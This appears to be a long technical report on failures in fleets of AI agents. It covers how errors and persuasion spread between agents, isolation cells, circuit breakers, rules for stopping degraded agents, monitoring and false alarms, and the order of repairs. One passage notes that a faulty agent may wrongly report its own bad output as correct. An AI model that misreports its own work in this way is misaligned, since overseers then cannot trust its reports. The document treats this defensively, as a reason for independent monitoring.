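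Dividing only the technical layer can fail to contain an outbreak. Suppose an operator splits the fleet into 16 groups with separate tools and credentials but still lets every agent message every other. If each affected agent spreads the fault to more than one other agent on average through persuasion alone, the outbreak can reach all the groups, and adding more groups won't stop it.

The split can fail even when a faulty agent affects an average of only 0.4 others through persuasion. If each agent keeps as many technical contacts as before, now all inside its own group, a faulty agent still affects an average of 0.8 agents there through those contacts, plus 0.4 anywhere in the fleet through persuasion. The total remains 1.2, and in a large fleet the outbreak still reaches 31% of agents. The split helps if it removes contacts. For example, halving the average number affected through technical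 contacts to 0.4 would lower the total to 0.8.

Messages also need their own controls. An operator can limit which agents may message which others, label whether text comes from another agent or from the receiving agent's owner, and prevent another agent's request from carrying the owner's permissions. Nagaraj and Lee leave open whether using several different models helps less against persuasion than against technical attacks, but they suspect it does, since a persuasive request targets a task and not a particular program.

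### Agents that defer to one another

Agents can also make each other worse just by following what the others do. In the monograph's model, each agent adds a share r of its peers' average harm to its own. If r is one half, a unit of harm leads to another half, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two. In general, the fleet's average harm is multiplied by 1/(1 − r), a factor economists call the social multiplier. At r = 0.6 the factor is 2.5, and the expected shortfall in the earlier example rises from 0.75 to 1.875.

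If r is constant, deference multiplies the risks that agents already share but does not create new shared risks. In a large fleet with no common shock, deference raises the average harm, but harm hardly varies between episodes.

The outcome changes if agents defer more under stress, perhaps because they have little time or little evidence of their own. Suppose that no two agents run on the same model and that r is 0.1 in normal episodes but 0.6 in the 3% of episodes that are stressful. The average cost is then 0.167 in a normal episode and 0.375 in a stressful one. The expected shortfall is 0.292, well above the overall average of 0.173, and adding agents does not eliminate the difference. The agents' own mistakes are independent, but their costs rise together because they all start to rely more on each other at the same time.

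These agents still share the stressful conditions. Splitting the fleet into groups that face separate conditions therefore narrows the gap, but slowly. With 16 groups about a fifth of the gap remains, and with 64 groups about a tenth. Even this progress requires stress to strike each group independently, which wouldn't happen with trading agents in a market crash.

Nagaraj and Lee call the idea that AI agents defer more under stress a conjecture, as nobody had tested it when they wrote. The experiment they cite, by Hansen and Lee in 2025, found that language models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals in the original human version. This is fairly reassuring about ordinary conditions. When instructed to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd in some cases where doing so was profitable, so r may depend partly on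 how the operator words the instructions.

*Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of simulated asset markets, found that a mix of different language models could produce widely varying market behaviour without any outside shock. This is a reason not to rely on a mix of models alone for stability, though it doesn't establish that deference caused the behaviour or that stress increases deference.

If many agents fail in the same hour, an operator would find it hard to tell from records of harm whether the cause was a common shock, contagion or deference, because all three look alike in the totals. Nagaraj and Lee suggest separating them by deliberately varying conditions, such as which agents may message each other. They also point out that a fleet may have had only one fleet-wide failure, or none, so the most important probability, that of a fleet-wide failure, is the hardest to estimate.

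### How many links a fleet can afford

Links between agents can spread errors, but agents also use them to correct each other. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) ask whether a fleet can have enough links for reliable answers but few enough to stop errors from spreading.

These models track a single false claim. At any moment, an agent has not encountered the claim, has received it, is repeating it as true, or has rejected it. An agent that rejected the claim can later lose the correction and become vulnerable again.

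In a randomly connected fleet of similar agents, the average b is enough to predict whether a fault will grow. Agents in a real fleet may differ in how many others they contact and how easily they believe a claim. The invasion factor accounts for these differences. It is the growth rate that the spread settles into after a few rounds, while most of the fleet has not yet encountered the claim. A factor of 1.2 means that each round involves about 20% more agents than the one before.

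Niu and colleagues use a table with one row and one column for each agent to calculate how a claim spreads. Each entry is the average number of times the column's agent, while repeating the claim, would get the row's agent to repeat it. Multiplying a list of affected agents by this table gives the expected list for the next round. After many multiplications, the numbers in the list grow or shrink by a steady factor each time. That factor is the table's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue.

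The paper's first theorem states that, in the model, a newly introduced claim dies out if the spectral radius is below one and grows if it is above one. Correction can lower the spectral radius in three ways: agents can check the facts before they meet the claim, reject the claim before repeating it, or correct themselves sooner after repeating it.

When every agent has k links and the agents are otherwise alike, the invasion factor is q × t × k, where t is the average number of times the claim crosses a link before the sender corrects itself and q is the chance that the recipient repeats it. Distributing the links unevenly increases the factor. If an orchestrator exchanges messages with 31 agents that never contact each other, the average agent has just under two links. But the spectral radius of the link table is the square root of 31, so the factor is the same as if every agent had about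 5.6 links.

#### Reliable votes

Niu and colleagues model the benefits of links as a majority vote. Each agent has its own answer and one from each neighbour, all independent and equally likely to be right, and it adopts the majority answer.

In one example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and the target is 90%. An agent with 14 neighbours has 15 votes, including its own, and is right about 89% of the time. A fifteenth neighbour does not improve accuracy, because an even number of votes can tie. With 16 neighbours and 17 votes, accuracy just passes 90%, so each agent needs at least 16 links.

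Keeping the invasion factor below one puts an upper limit on the number of links. In the example, the claim crosses each link 0.12 times on average (t = 0.12), so k must be less than 1/(0.12q).

| Chance that a recipient repeats the claim | Links that keep the factor below one | Links that also give 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | Any number up to 31 | 16 to 31 |
| 1 in 3 | Up to 24 | 16 to 24 |
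| 2 in 3 | Up to 12 | None |

The two requirements become incompatible once the chance exceeds about 52%. According to the second theorem, no arrangement of links can avoid this, because if every agent needs at least 16 links, the invasion factor cannot be lower than in a network where every agent has exactly 16. The best design therefore spreads the links evenly rather than routing everything through one orchestrator.

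The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that answers are independent. Agents that share a model also share mistakes and, as in the common-shock result, adding voters offsets only the mistakes they don't share. If every agent gets the same 15% of questions wrong in the same way, a majority vote can be right at most 85% of the time. No number of links would then reach the 90% target, and the links would still carry false claims.

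#### When density stops mattering

The upper limit on links also depends on the assumption that each extra link carries as much traffic as the others. Niu and colleagues also consider agents that split a fixed sending budget equally among their recipients. Their third theorem shows that the invasion factor then equals q times the budget in any network where every agent has at least one recipient. With a budget of 1.8, the factor is 0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 for the three values of q in the table, regardless of the number of links.

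Neither assumption is right for every fleet. An agent that posts to a shared channel reaches every reader in full, so exposure grows with the number of readers. An agent that has time to consult only three colleagues per task is closer to the fixed-budget assumption. The majority-vote calculation assumes that every neighbour's answer arrives, but agents that ration their messages may have fewer votes to count.

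Niu and colleagues simulated the spread 21,000 times in fleets of 32 agents, and counted an outbreak when at least seven different agents had repeated the claim. With equal traffic on every link and a 1-in-3 chance of repeating the claim, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at 16 links per agent (invasion factor 0.64) and 19.6% at 30 links (invasion factor 1.2). With a 2-in-3 chance, the outbreak rates were 26.6% at 16 links and 58.4% at 30.

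In a fleet of this size, risk therefore rises gradually across the threshold, much as Jiang and colleagues found for small percolation networks. Under the fixed budget, at an invasion factor of 1.2, outbreaks still occurred in anywhere from 15.8% to 28.2% of runs, depending on the number of links. Density no longer affected the threshold, but it affected how often an error spread widely. The simulations use the same rules as the theory, so they test the mathematics and not whether agents behave this way. The same paper addresses agents' behavior in a small experiment with a real model.

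### One-way chains

The invasion factor can be zero even in a fleet where one error affects every agent. Suppose ten agents work in a line, each passing its result to the next, as when one agent researches a report, another drafts it and others edit it. An error by the first agent can affect all the others, but errors travel only forwards, so the spread always ends by the last agent and the spectral radius is zero.

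Kissack, Drysdale and Johnson (2026), in *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models*, prove a general version of this while studying epilepsy. If every link has a weight of one, the spectral radius is zero for a network without loops, exactly one for a network whose loops share no nodes, and greater than one for a network with overlapping loops. The spectral radius therefore depends on whether an error can return to an agent it has already passed through.

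If each agent in a line of ten has a 90% chance of accepting an error from the agent before it, an error by the first agent reaches the tenth 39% of the time and affects 6.5 of the ten agents on average. If the tenth agent also reports back to the first, the line becomes a loop and the spectral radius rises from zero to 0.9, even though the error affects the same average number of agents on its first pass. A hierarchy can spread an error to more agents with a spectral radius of zero. For example, an orchestrator that instructs ten agents, each of which instructs ten more, can mislead all 110 of them.

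This is consistent with the theorems of Niu and colleagues. The first is only about whether an error keeps growing or dies out, and the sending-budget theorem does not apply to a line of agents that ends, because the last agent has no one to send to. Niu and colleagues also note that a network's structure can affect the final size of a cascade.

One-way links between teams can greatly increase the total number of agents affected by a fault. *Directed Cascades Generate New Critical Universality Classes* (Sornette, Lippiello and Petrillo, 2026) studies this effect in earthquakes and other chain reactions. Its formula can be applied to three large teams in which each affected agent affects an average of 0.8 others on its own team and 0.4 on the next. An error in the first team then affects an average of five agents there, ten in the second team and 20 in the third. The total is 35, compared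 with five without the links, but the spectral radius is 0.8 in both cases because errors don't pass back to earlier teams.

When each team is exactly at its threshold, linking teams in sequence also makes very large cascades much less rare. With one team, a cascade 10,000 times larger than another is about 100 times less likely. Sornette and colleagues show that it is about ten times less likely with two teams in sequence, and about three times less likely with three. These figures assume an unlimited supply of agents. In a real fleet, the number of agents would limit the size of the largest cascades.

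An invasion factor below one is therefore a poor safety test for work that flows in one direction. An operator with a map of the links can instead take each agent in turn and add up how many agents an error starting there is expected to affect over all rounds. In the line of ten, this would show that the first agent is the most important one to check.

### Isolation cells

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) propose dividing a fleet into isolation cells, which are groups of agents with limits on what can pass from one group to another. They argue that the size of a cell then limits the worst cascade, whatever happens inside the cell. A circuit breaker between cells would stop traffic when a fault begins to cross.

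The contagion model supports dividing a fleet into cells to contain a fault that starts in one place. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation at b = 2, a large outbreak reached 80% of an undivided fleet, but only 20% of a fleet with four cells and 5% of one with 16. Within the affected cell, 80% of agents still fail, so cells neither prevent the outbreak nor make it milder for the agents inside. Cells also limit the damage from a one-way chain if the chain stays within one cell.

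The bound applies separately to each starting point. An attacker who gets into four of 16 cells can cause four times the damage, and one who gets into all 16 can reach as much of the fleet as if there were no cells. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that the cells need separate credentials, identity systems and software suppliers. At the support desk, putting the refunds and repairs agents in different cells would do little to contain a fault in the identity service that both use. Cells also would not contain a bad update to a shared model, because it would reach all of them at once.

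Cells also limit the exchange of corrections. Combining the proposal with Niu and colleagues' majority-vote example gives a rough idea of the harm. The table assumes that agents are right 65% of the time and can compare answers with everyone in their own cell but no others.

| Cells in a fleet of 32 | Most agents that one fault can reach | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 96% |
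| 2 | 16 | 89% |
| 4 | 8 | 80% |
| 8 | 4 | 72% |
| 32 | 1 | 65% |

Even two cells narrowly miss the 90% target. With eight cells, most of the benefit of voting is gone. If the agents' mistakes overlap a great deal, voting helps less to begin with, so dividing the fleet reduces accuracy less.

A simple program could avoid part of this trade-off by collecting answers from all the cells and counting them without showing any agent what the others said. The fleet could still vote, and false claims would have no new path between agents. Every cell would depend on the program, but counting software is much easier to test than a language model. This method works for questions with short answers that a program can compare, but less well for draft reports.

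Cells also limit capacity, because an overloaded cell cannot hand work to an idle one. That kind of load sharing reduced large cascades in the sandpile model of Brummitt and colleagues. An operator could let work pass between cells in a fixed form, such as an order number and an amount, while blocking free text. This would make it harder for an agent to persuade agents in other cells, though a wrong amount would still get through.

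There is little practical experience with controls on how agents affect each other. Telukunta and colleagues examined 22 tools for running agents and found that none had full controls of this kind and only three had partial ones. They found no such controls in public accounts of 35 company deployments. They counted anything undocumented as absent, and companies rarely publish such details, so the controls may be more common than they found. The paper does not test whether isolation cells work.

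*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, finds that research on isolating agents from each other is less systematic than research on attacks through users or the environment. It recommends tests that record which boundary a fault crosses first, which it crosses later, and whether the system can recover after shared memory is compromised.

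## When a degraded component should stop

Suppose the refunds agent at the support desk still answers every message, but one answer in five is now wrong. If it carries on, wrong refunds go out and other agents may act on them. If it stops, the errors stop, but customers wait and every component that relies on the agent loses its support. The percolation models can't represent this choice because their nodes either work fully or fail completely.

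### A rule for one agent

A simple rule, offered here as an illustration and not as a tested method, compares the expected costs for each task. A degraded agent makes an error with probability e, and checks catch a share d of its errors. A missed error costs L, a caught one costs r, and leaving the task undone costs F. The agent should keep working only if

e[(1 − d)L + dr] < F.

If e = 0.2, d = 0.6, L = 50, r = 2 and F = 3, the expected loss from continuing is 0.2 × (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 2) = 4.24 per task. This is more than F, so the agent should stop. If the checks caught 90% of errors, the loss would be 1.36 and the agent should continue. The break-even catch rate is about 73%.

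The first answer can change when other agents depend on the degraded one. If stopping it also halts two others, with a loss of 3 each, F rises to 9, and carrying on becomes the better option, with an expected loss of 4.24. But the agents that would lose a service are often the same ones that would receive the errors, so an operator who counts dependants only in F will keep bad agents running too long. In the contagion model of the previous section, a fault that each agent passes to 0.8 others on average reaches five agents in all. If a missed error causes a loss of 50 at each of the five, L is 250, the expected loss from carrying on is about 20, and the agent should stop after all.

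In a gray failure nobody knows e or d, but the rule can be applied without knowing them separately. The checker's logs show the rate of caught errors, e × d. A person can estimate the rate of missed errors, e × (1 − d), by auditing a random sample of the work that went out. In the example, missed errors account for 4.00 of the 4.24, so the audit matters far more than the logs.

F is partly a design choice, because a caller that can use a stored or default answer loses less when the component it depends on stops. Grid engineers use similar protections. Valdez and colleagues list local control stations and backup power for control equipment among those that make coupled networks more robust.

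### Between working and stopping

Most of the middle courses change one term of the rule. The table uses the numbers from the first example.

| Course | What changes | Expected cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Nothing | 4.24 |
| Stop | The task is left undone | 3.00 |
| Closer checking | Checks catch 90% of errors | 1.36, plus the cost of checking |
| Reduced duties | A missed error costs at most 20 | 1.84, plus the work the agent can no longer do |
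| Fallback model | The agent errs on 10% of tasks | 2.12 |

Closer checking can mean reviewing each action before it happens. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails that examine every proposed tool call and pass it, block it, or return it with feedback, such as a note that the user ID is missing. The agent can revise the call a limited number of times.

Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested verification in a controlled setting by planting faults that led to plausible but wrong answers. With verification, no wrong answer went undetected. They chose the faults themselves, so the result shows that verification can work but does not estimate d for a live system.

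Adding a checker also adds a dependency. *Governed MCP* (2026) requires every tool call to pass a checking model, and if that model is unavailable, the gateway refuses all calls from all agents until the model recovers. Refusing calls is a sensible default for payments, but refusing harmless lookups as well turns one failed checker into a full outage.

Checks can also hide an agent's degradation, because its finished work looks fine if they block most of its errors. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that monitors should record what an agent attempts, not only what passes the checks.

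Reduced duties limit the damage from each error. The refunds agent could keep handling refunds under 20 dollars, or draft replies for a person to send. In read-only mode, it could look up orders but not make payments or write to the memory store. Even then, it could give a wrong answer to a customer or to another agent that still has permission to pay.

Switching to a fallback model helps if the fault is in the model, but it doesn't fix stale notes in the memory store. It can also cause the kind of degradation it is meant to fix. *MeshHeal* (2026) simulated degradation by switching two agents to a weaker model and leaving their declared abilities unchanged. An operator does the same thing by moving an agent to a cheaper backup without updating the list of what it can do, and the orchestrator will keep sending that agent the hard cases until the list is updated.

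### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops calls to a degraded component from the caller's side. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes a small program that sits between the caller and the component and has three states: closed, open and half-open. While closed, it lets calls through and counts recent failures. If there are too many within a set time, it opens, and calls fail immediately without reaching the component. After a waiting period, it becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through. It closes if they all succeed and opens again if any of them fails. The half-open state keeps a recovering component from receiving all its old traffic at once. Microsoft also recommends a manual override for faults whose repair times vary widely.

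Several designs adapt the circuit breaker to agents. *HiveMind* (2026) puts a breaker in front of a model service that many agents share. By default, it opens when half of the last 20 requests have failed, waits ten seconds and sends one trial request. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) gives each tool its own breaker and routes work around a tool while its breaker is open. After a successful trial, the tool returns to full use over several calls.

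These breakers suit components that stop or slow down, but they are poor at catching gray failures. An ordinary breaker counts a wrong refund as a success because it arrives on time and without an error code. Suresh Babu and Agrawal similarly criticise breakers for not distinguishing a timeout from stale context or an inconsistent answer. Connecting the breaker to a checker that recognises wrong answers would only partly help. With *HiveMind*'s default settings, an agent that is wrong 20% of the time would reach the threshold in about 0.3% of 20-request windows, and it would pass a single trial 80% of the time. A breaker for wrong answers needs a lower threshold and many more trials.

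Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, raises a more basic objection in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022). He imagines a database split into three parts by the first letter of the customer's name. A convention for people called Aaron overloads the part for A to H. Opening the breaker would also cut off Jane and Tracy, whose parts still work, but leaving it closed would help no one. The caller usually can't tell which calls would succeed, because that depends on how the database works internally. Brooker adds that a breaker can also defeat a system of isolation cells by treating one failed cell as a failure of the whole system.

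Microsoft warns about using one circuit breaker for several independent providers. Agents probably make the problem worse, because an agent's faults can depend on the subject of its work. A refunds agent might be wrong only about orders paid in foreign currency. A breaker for those orders alone would be ideal, but someone has to discover the pattern first.

Circuit breakers are also hard to configure. *Napkin Problem 11*, an engineer's account that draws on experience at Shopify, warns readers that their breaker is "almost certainly configured wrong". In its example, the breaker opens after three failures, each taking five seconds to time out, and stays open for 15 seconds. A worker whose calls keep failing therefore spends half its time waiting for timeouts. Cutting the timeout to one second would free the worker for 15 of every 18 seconds, but a language model may need more than a second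 to produce a good answer.

### Stopping healthy parts to save the rest

It can also be worth stopping components that are working properly. When demand on a power grid exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 50 or 60 hertz. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage. To prevent this, automatic relays disconnect blocks of customers at preset frequencies, which is called load shedding. Protection systems or operators may also split the grid into islands, each of which must immediately balance its own supply and demand. Reconnecting them later takes care.

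Adilson Motter's 2004 paper *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* studied an extreme version of this defence. The simulated networks had 5,000 nodes, and every node sent traffic to every other along the shortest route. Each node could carry 50% more than its normal load and failed if it received more. Removing only the five busiest nodes sent their traffic elsewhere, and the resulting overloads left about 6% of the network connected.

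Motter then repeated the attack and removed many of the least busy nodes before the overloads spread. This left about 60% of the network connected. Nodes at the edge of a network create more traffic than they carry for others, so removing them relieves the centre. The cascade continues if too few nodes are removed, but if too many are, the removals cause most of the damage.

The result depends on a pause between the first failure and the overloads, and on someone knowing the load on every node. It also measures only how many nodes stay connected, so a hospital counts the same as a billboard. A support desk needs to rank its work by importance as well as by load. If the model service is short of capacity, the desk could first suspend weekly summaries and satisfaction surveys, which use the service heavily but don't hold up any other agent.

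Some orchestrators already shed load. Engineers at Slack put circuit breakers in the program that coordinates their software builds and tests, so that it defers or drops requests when the services it depends on are degraded. This also limits retries, which can prolong an overload. An isolation cell is the nearest equivalent of a grid island, but only if it has its own model service and credentials, which it needs just as an island needs its own power station.

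### Actions that cannot be undone

The rule above treats every missed error as a harm to weigh against other harms. Nagaraj and Lee argue that errors such as completing a wrong payment or deleting a database need separate treatment, because detecting them later cannot reverse them.

Their argument rests on two assumptions. The harmful action takes no time, so a monitor learns of it only when the harm is done. And the rate Λ at which such actions occur depends only on what the agent is able to do, not on any monitoring or intervention while it runs. The chance of at least one such action in a period T is then

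1 − e^(−ΛT),

where e is the mathematical constant and not the error rate. For an agent that takes one such action every 1,000 days on average, the chance is about 31% over a year. It stays at 31% with one monitor or a hundred. Only a change made in advance, such as removing the agent's permission to make payments, can lower it.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their conclusion follows almost entirely from their assumptions. In an earlier version of the result, for a single agent, they assume that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. If review can block it with probability q, the minimum loss they derive is multiplied by 1 − q. In their illustrative example, irreversible actions cost an average of about $148,000 in the worst 1% of episodes and the operator is willing to accept $2,500, so review would have to block more than 98% of such actions.

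A delay changes the result differently, by giving a monitor time to act. If the desk holds each refund for ten minutes before paying it, a monitor that needs two minutes to detect a fault and stop the payment can do so in time. An approval step creates a similar interval. Nagaraj and Lee classify both as prevention rather than monitoring because both change the action, but in practice a delay is useless unless something checks the payment while it is on hold.

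The second assumption also leaves out lasting faults, which are common and include gray failures. Suppose a degraded refunds agent would make 100 wrong payments in a day. Stopping it after the tenth recovers none of those ten but prevents the other 90. Detection after the fact is therefore still valuable when a fault lasts, even though it is useless against a single error that comes without warning. An operator needs both a limit on the agent's irreversible actions and a way to stop the agent.

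### The cost of false alarms

The discussion so far assumes that the operator knows the agent is degraded. In practice the operator has only an alarm, and most alarms may be false. Suppose that 1% of agents are degraded at any time, and that a monitor flags 90% of the degraded agents and 5% of the healthy ones. Only about 15% of the flagged agents are degraded, because healthy agents are so much more numerous.

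If healthy agents err on 2% of tasks and degraded ones on 20%, with the other numbers as in the first example, the expected loss from letting a flagged agent work is about 1.0 per task. Stopping it causes a loss of 3, so one alarm doesn't justify stopping. A second alarm from an equally good and independent monitor raises the chance of degradation to 77% and the expected loss to about 3.3, which just justifies stopping. A reasonable response to the first alarm is to check the agent's work more closely, which is easy to reverse and provides evidence for the next decision.

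But the second monitor has to be independent. Nagaraj and Lee show that if half of the noise in each monitor's readings is common to all of them, adding monitors can never reduce the noise in their average by more than half. For example, if five monitors read the same log and the log is wrong, they are barely better than one.

Waiting for more evidence also takes time. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the average delay before detection is

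Δ × (½ + ln(1/α)/D),

where Δ is the time between checks, α is the false-alarm level the operator accepts, and D is the amount of evidence in each check. Their example is a trading agent whose position is drifting towards a limit that it will reach in 20 seconds. With checks every 0.1 seconds, α = 0.001 and D = 0.2, detection takes about 3.5 seconds. Accepting ten times as high a false-alarm level saves only about 1.2 seconds. Checking every 30 seconds instead raises the delay to more than 17 minutes. In this case, checking more often is a much better way to gain speed than tolerating more false alarms.

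Real guardrails raise false alarms on harmless work. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) includes an audit of the mistakes of one guardrail, AGrail. It had flagged harmless reading of logs or error messages in 15 cases and the listing or counting of files in 15. Engineers use the same commands to find out why an agent is failing, so a guardrail like this could block the diagnosis. To limit such errors, *Governed MCP* refuses a call only if the checking model classifies it as dangerous with more than 90% confidence. Between 70% and 90%, it allows the call but logs a warning.

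False alarms do the most harm when they happen together. A bad update to a shared monitor could flag every agent at the desk in the same minute. If the rule were applied to each agent separately with F fixed at 3, it would stop them all, even though F rises with each agent that stops because fewer are left to take over the work. An operator could cap the number of agents the system may stop without a person's approval.

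### Who should decide

An agent can report some of its own problems, such as a missing credential or a tool that doesn't respond. It is a poor judge of its own reasoning, because the fault that makes it issue a wrong refund may also make it report that the refund is right. *The cognitive companion* (2026) proposes a separate monitor that runs alongside the agent and looks for looping reasoning, because a looping agent keeps producing text that human operators may mistake for progress. An agent's request to stop is usually worth honouring, but its claim to be healthy is weak evidence.

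Neighbouring agents see the bad output first and can refuse it within seconds. But Brooker's objection applies here too, because each neighbour sees only its own share of the work. A neighbour may also be faulty or under an attacker's control. If the system averages the neighbours' ratings, an attacker can move the result as far as they like with one false rating. Taking the median prevents this as long as fewer than half the ratings are false, but Nagaraj and Lee calculate that it makes detection about 57% slower.

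The orchestrator is usually better placed to apply the rule because it can see which agents depend on the faulty one and which could take over. It can also match the response to the fault. Suresh Babu and Agrawal built an orchestrator that infers the likely type of failure and then chooses a response, such as retrying, using another tool, continuing with reduced service, asking a person or stopping. They compared it with simpler methods on 100 tasks with planted faults.

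| Method | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with only one recovery attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Response matched to the fault | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| Always retry | 94.5% | 85.3% |
| Always plan the task again | 93.8% | 88.2% |

The advantage is largest when few attempts are available, as during an overload. But the comparison measures only the recovery of single tasks, not decisions to take an agent out of service.

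If the orchestrator decides when agents stop, something else has to decide when the orchestrator stops. The orchestrator may run on the same model as the agents it evaluates, and stopping it disrupts more than stopping any of them. A fixed program with a few simple limits, such as a maximum total of refunds per hour, is a better guard than another language model because it doesn't share the model's mistakes. For ordinary agents, the authority to intervene can depend on how disruptive the intervention is. A neighbouring agent could refuse an agent's output for a minute on its own authority, but only the orchestrator or a person could remove that agent from service.

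All of this assumes that one organisation runs every agent. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation loses this control when its agents work with other companies' agents under shared rules, and that open environments have no central authority. If a courier's delivery agent begins to send wrong arrival dates, the shop cannot stop that agent and can only refuse the dates, tell the courier and decide what its own agents should do without them.

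## Models of the best order of repair

A large failure usually leaves more broken components than engineers can repair at once. Losses build up until each service returns, and a repaired component may be useless until others are repaired too. This makes the order of repair a scheduling problem, which researchers have studied for decades for power lines, roads and water pipes damaged by storms and earthquakes. None of the models in this section was built for AI agents, so they apply to agents only by analogy.

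### One crew and six repairs

The following illustration uses invented numbers. One crew has to repair six components of a support desk.

| Component | Repair time | Value once working | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity service | 1 hour | None by itself | Nothing |
| Model service | 2 hours | None by itself | Nothing |
| Orchestrator | 1 hour | None by itself | Nothing |
| Checking agent | 1 hour | None by itself | Nothing |
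| Customer agent | 1 hour | 10 units an hour | All four components above |
| Reporting agent | 1 hour | 2 units an hour | Identity and model services |

The crew can repair an agent before the things it depends on are restored, but the agent produces no value until they are. The loss from each agent is its hourly value multiplied by the hours until it works again.

| Order of repair | Customer agent works after | Reporting agent works after | Total loss |
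|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, reporting, identity, model, orchestrator, checking | 7 hours | 5 hours | 80 |
| Identity, model, reporting, orchestrator, checking, customer | 7 hours | 4 hours | 78 |
| Identity, model, orchestrator, checking, customer, reporting | 6 hours | 7 hours | 74 |

The order that loses 80 comes from ranking components by their stand-alone value, so the crew spends its first two hours on agents that cannot yet run. A loss of 74 is the lowest possible because the customer agent takes at least six hours to restore, and restoring the reporting agent first would reduce the loss from reports by at most 6 units while increasing the loss from customer service by 10.

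The best order of repair doesn't depend on precise values. The customer agent should be restored before the reporting agent as long as the reporting agent is worth less than a third as much, and both of the better orders begin with the identity and model services. A second repair crew would cut the loss to 38.

### Value divided by time

If no component needed another, repairing them in order of value divided by repair time, highest first, would give the lowest total loss. Suppose repair A takes *a* hours and restores *v* of value an hour, while repair B takes *b* hours and restores *w* an hour. Doing A first delays B by *a* hours and loses *wa*, while doing B first delays A by *b* hours and loses *vb*. A should therefore go first if *v/a* is greater than *w/b*. This rule goes back to a 1956 paper by W. E. Smith.

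When repairs have prerequisites, the rule fails for single components because it gives the identity service a value of zero. Nurre, Cavdaroglu and colleagues apply the rule to whole chains in *Restoring Infrastructure Systems*. They divide the value a chain would deliver by the time needed to finish its remaining repairs. The customer chain scores 10/6, or about 1.7, and the reporting chain scores 2/4, or 0.5, so the crew should start with the customer chain.

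This version can also choose a worse order, because chains share repairs. If the reporting agent were worth 4 an hour, its chain would score 1, and the customer chain would still go first, for a loss of 88. Repairing the reporting agent right after the two shared services would reduce the loss to 86. The rule misses this because it counts the three hours spent on those services in both chains' scores, although the crew repairs them only once. Recalculating the scores after those repairs would give the better order here, but no simple rule is known to work in every case.

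The best order of repair is hard to find because the value of one repair depends on which others the crew has already made. When jobs are independent, Smith's rule finds the best order by sorting them, even though six jobs can be done in 720 different orders and 20 jobs in about 2.4 × 10^18. Nurre and a co-author proved that their version of the problem is NP-hard even with one crew, one source of supply and one customer, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

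When components compete for limited supplies, even finding the best way to run a damaged system at a single moment can be hard. Kaul and Rumpf (2021), in *A Linear Input Dependence Model for Interdependent Networks*, note that this problem is NP-complete if a component shuts down whenever it receives less than it needs. They made the problem much easier by allowing partial operation, so that a component with 60% of its supply can run at up to 60% of its capacity. This assumption fits agents that share a slow model service reasonably well, but it doesn't fit an agent that lacks a required credential, because that agent can't operate partially.

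### Running before the checker is back

In the example so far, the customer agent waits for the checking agent. If it can run without the checking agent, the crew can repair, in order, the identity service, model service, orchestrator, customer agent, reporting agent and checking agent. The customer agent then returns after five hours and the reporting agent after six, and the loss falls from 74 to 62.

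This order leaves two hours of work unchecked, so it beats the fully checked order only if that work does less than 12 units of harm in total. A compromise is to repair the checking agent immediately after the customer agent and leave reporting until last, which loses 64 units and leaves only one hour unchecked. The compromise is the best choice if unchecked work does between 2 and 10 units of harm an hour. Below 2, the checking agent can wait until last, and above 10, the customer agent should not run without it.

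The estimate of harm must include rare, irreversible errors such as large wrong payments. If the customer agent could answer questions but not issue refunds during the unchecked hour, much of the value would return early with less of the risk. The infrastructure models below have no equivalent choice because they count every unit of electricity or water delivered as a benefit.

### Repair while the cascade is still running

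The crew in the example starts after the damage has stopped spreading, but Di Muro and colleagues modelled repair during a cascade between two fully dependent layers. In their model, only the mutual giant component works. After each round of damage, a failed node and its failed partner in the other layer can be repaired only if both are directly linked to the giant component of their own layer. Each pair that meets this condition returns to work with a fixed probability.

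Repairing nodes at the edge of the working part of the network makes sense in this model because a node repaired anywhere else would be cut off and fail again in the next round. In physical networks, crews can also reach these nodes more easily through the part that still works.

The system ends up either fully restored or fully collapsed. Di Muro and colleagues describe three phases. After a small initial loss, the system would survive without any repair. After a larger one, it survives only if the repair probability is high enough. After a still larger one, even repairing every eligible pair cannot prevent collapse.

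For example, if every node has five links in its own layer, the standard percolation equations predict that, without repair, the network collapses once the initial loss reaches about 53%. With a repair probability of 50%, the theory predicts full recovery after a loss of 60.8% but collapse after a loss of 60.9%. At a loss of 60%, a repair probability of 40% is enough for full recovery. The time to full recovery depends more on the repair probability than on the initial damage, because most of that time is spent waiting for the last few pairs to be repaired.

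Simulations with a million nodes per layer agreed well with the theory. The simulated and predicted thresholds differed most, by up to 8%, in networks with hubs. Those networks also had the widest range of damage in which repair could prevent collapse. A well-connected node is more likely to have a link to the surviving component, so hubs tend to become eligible for repair early.

The repair probability, however, applies to every eligible pair at once, so the number of repairs grows with the length of the edge instead of being limited by the number of crews. In the example with a 60% loss and a 40% repair probability, the paper's equations imply repairing about 13% of all pairs in the first round, or more than 130,000 pairs in a system of a million. A software platform that restarts failed agents automatically might manage roughly that many, but a team of engineers could not. The model doesn't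 show how well a fixed number of repairs per round would work.

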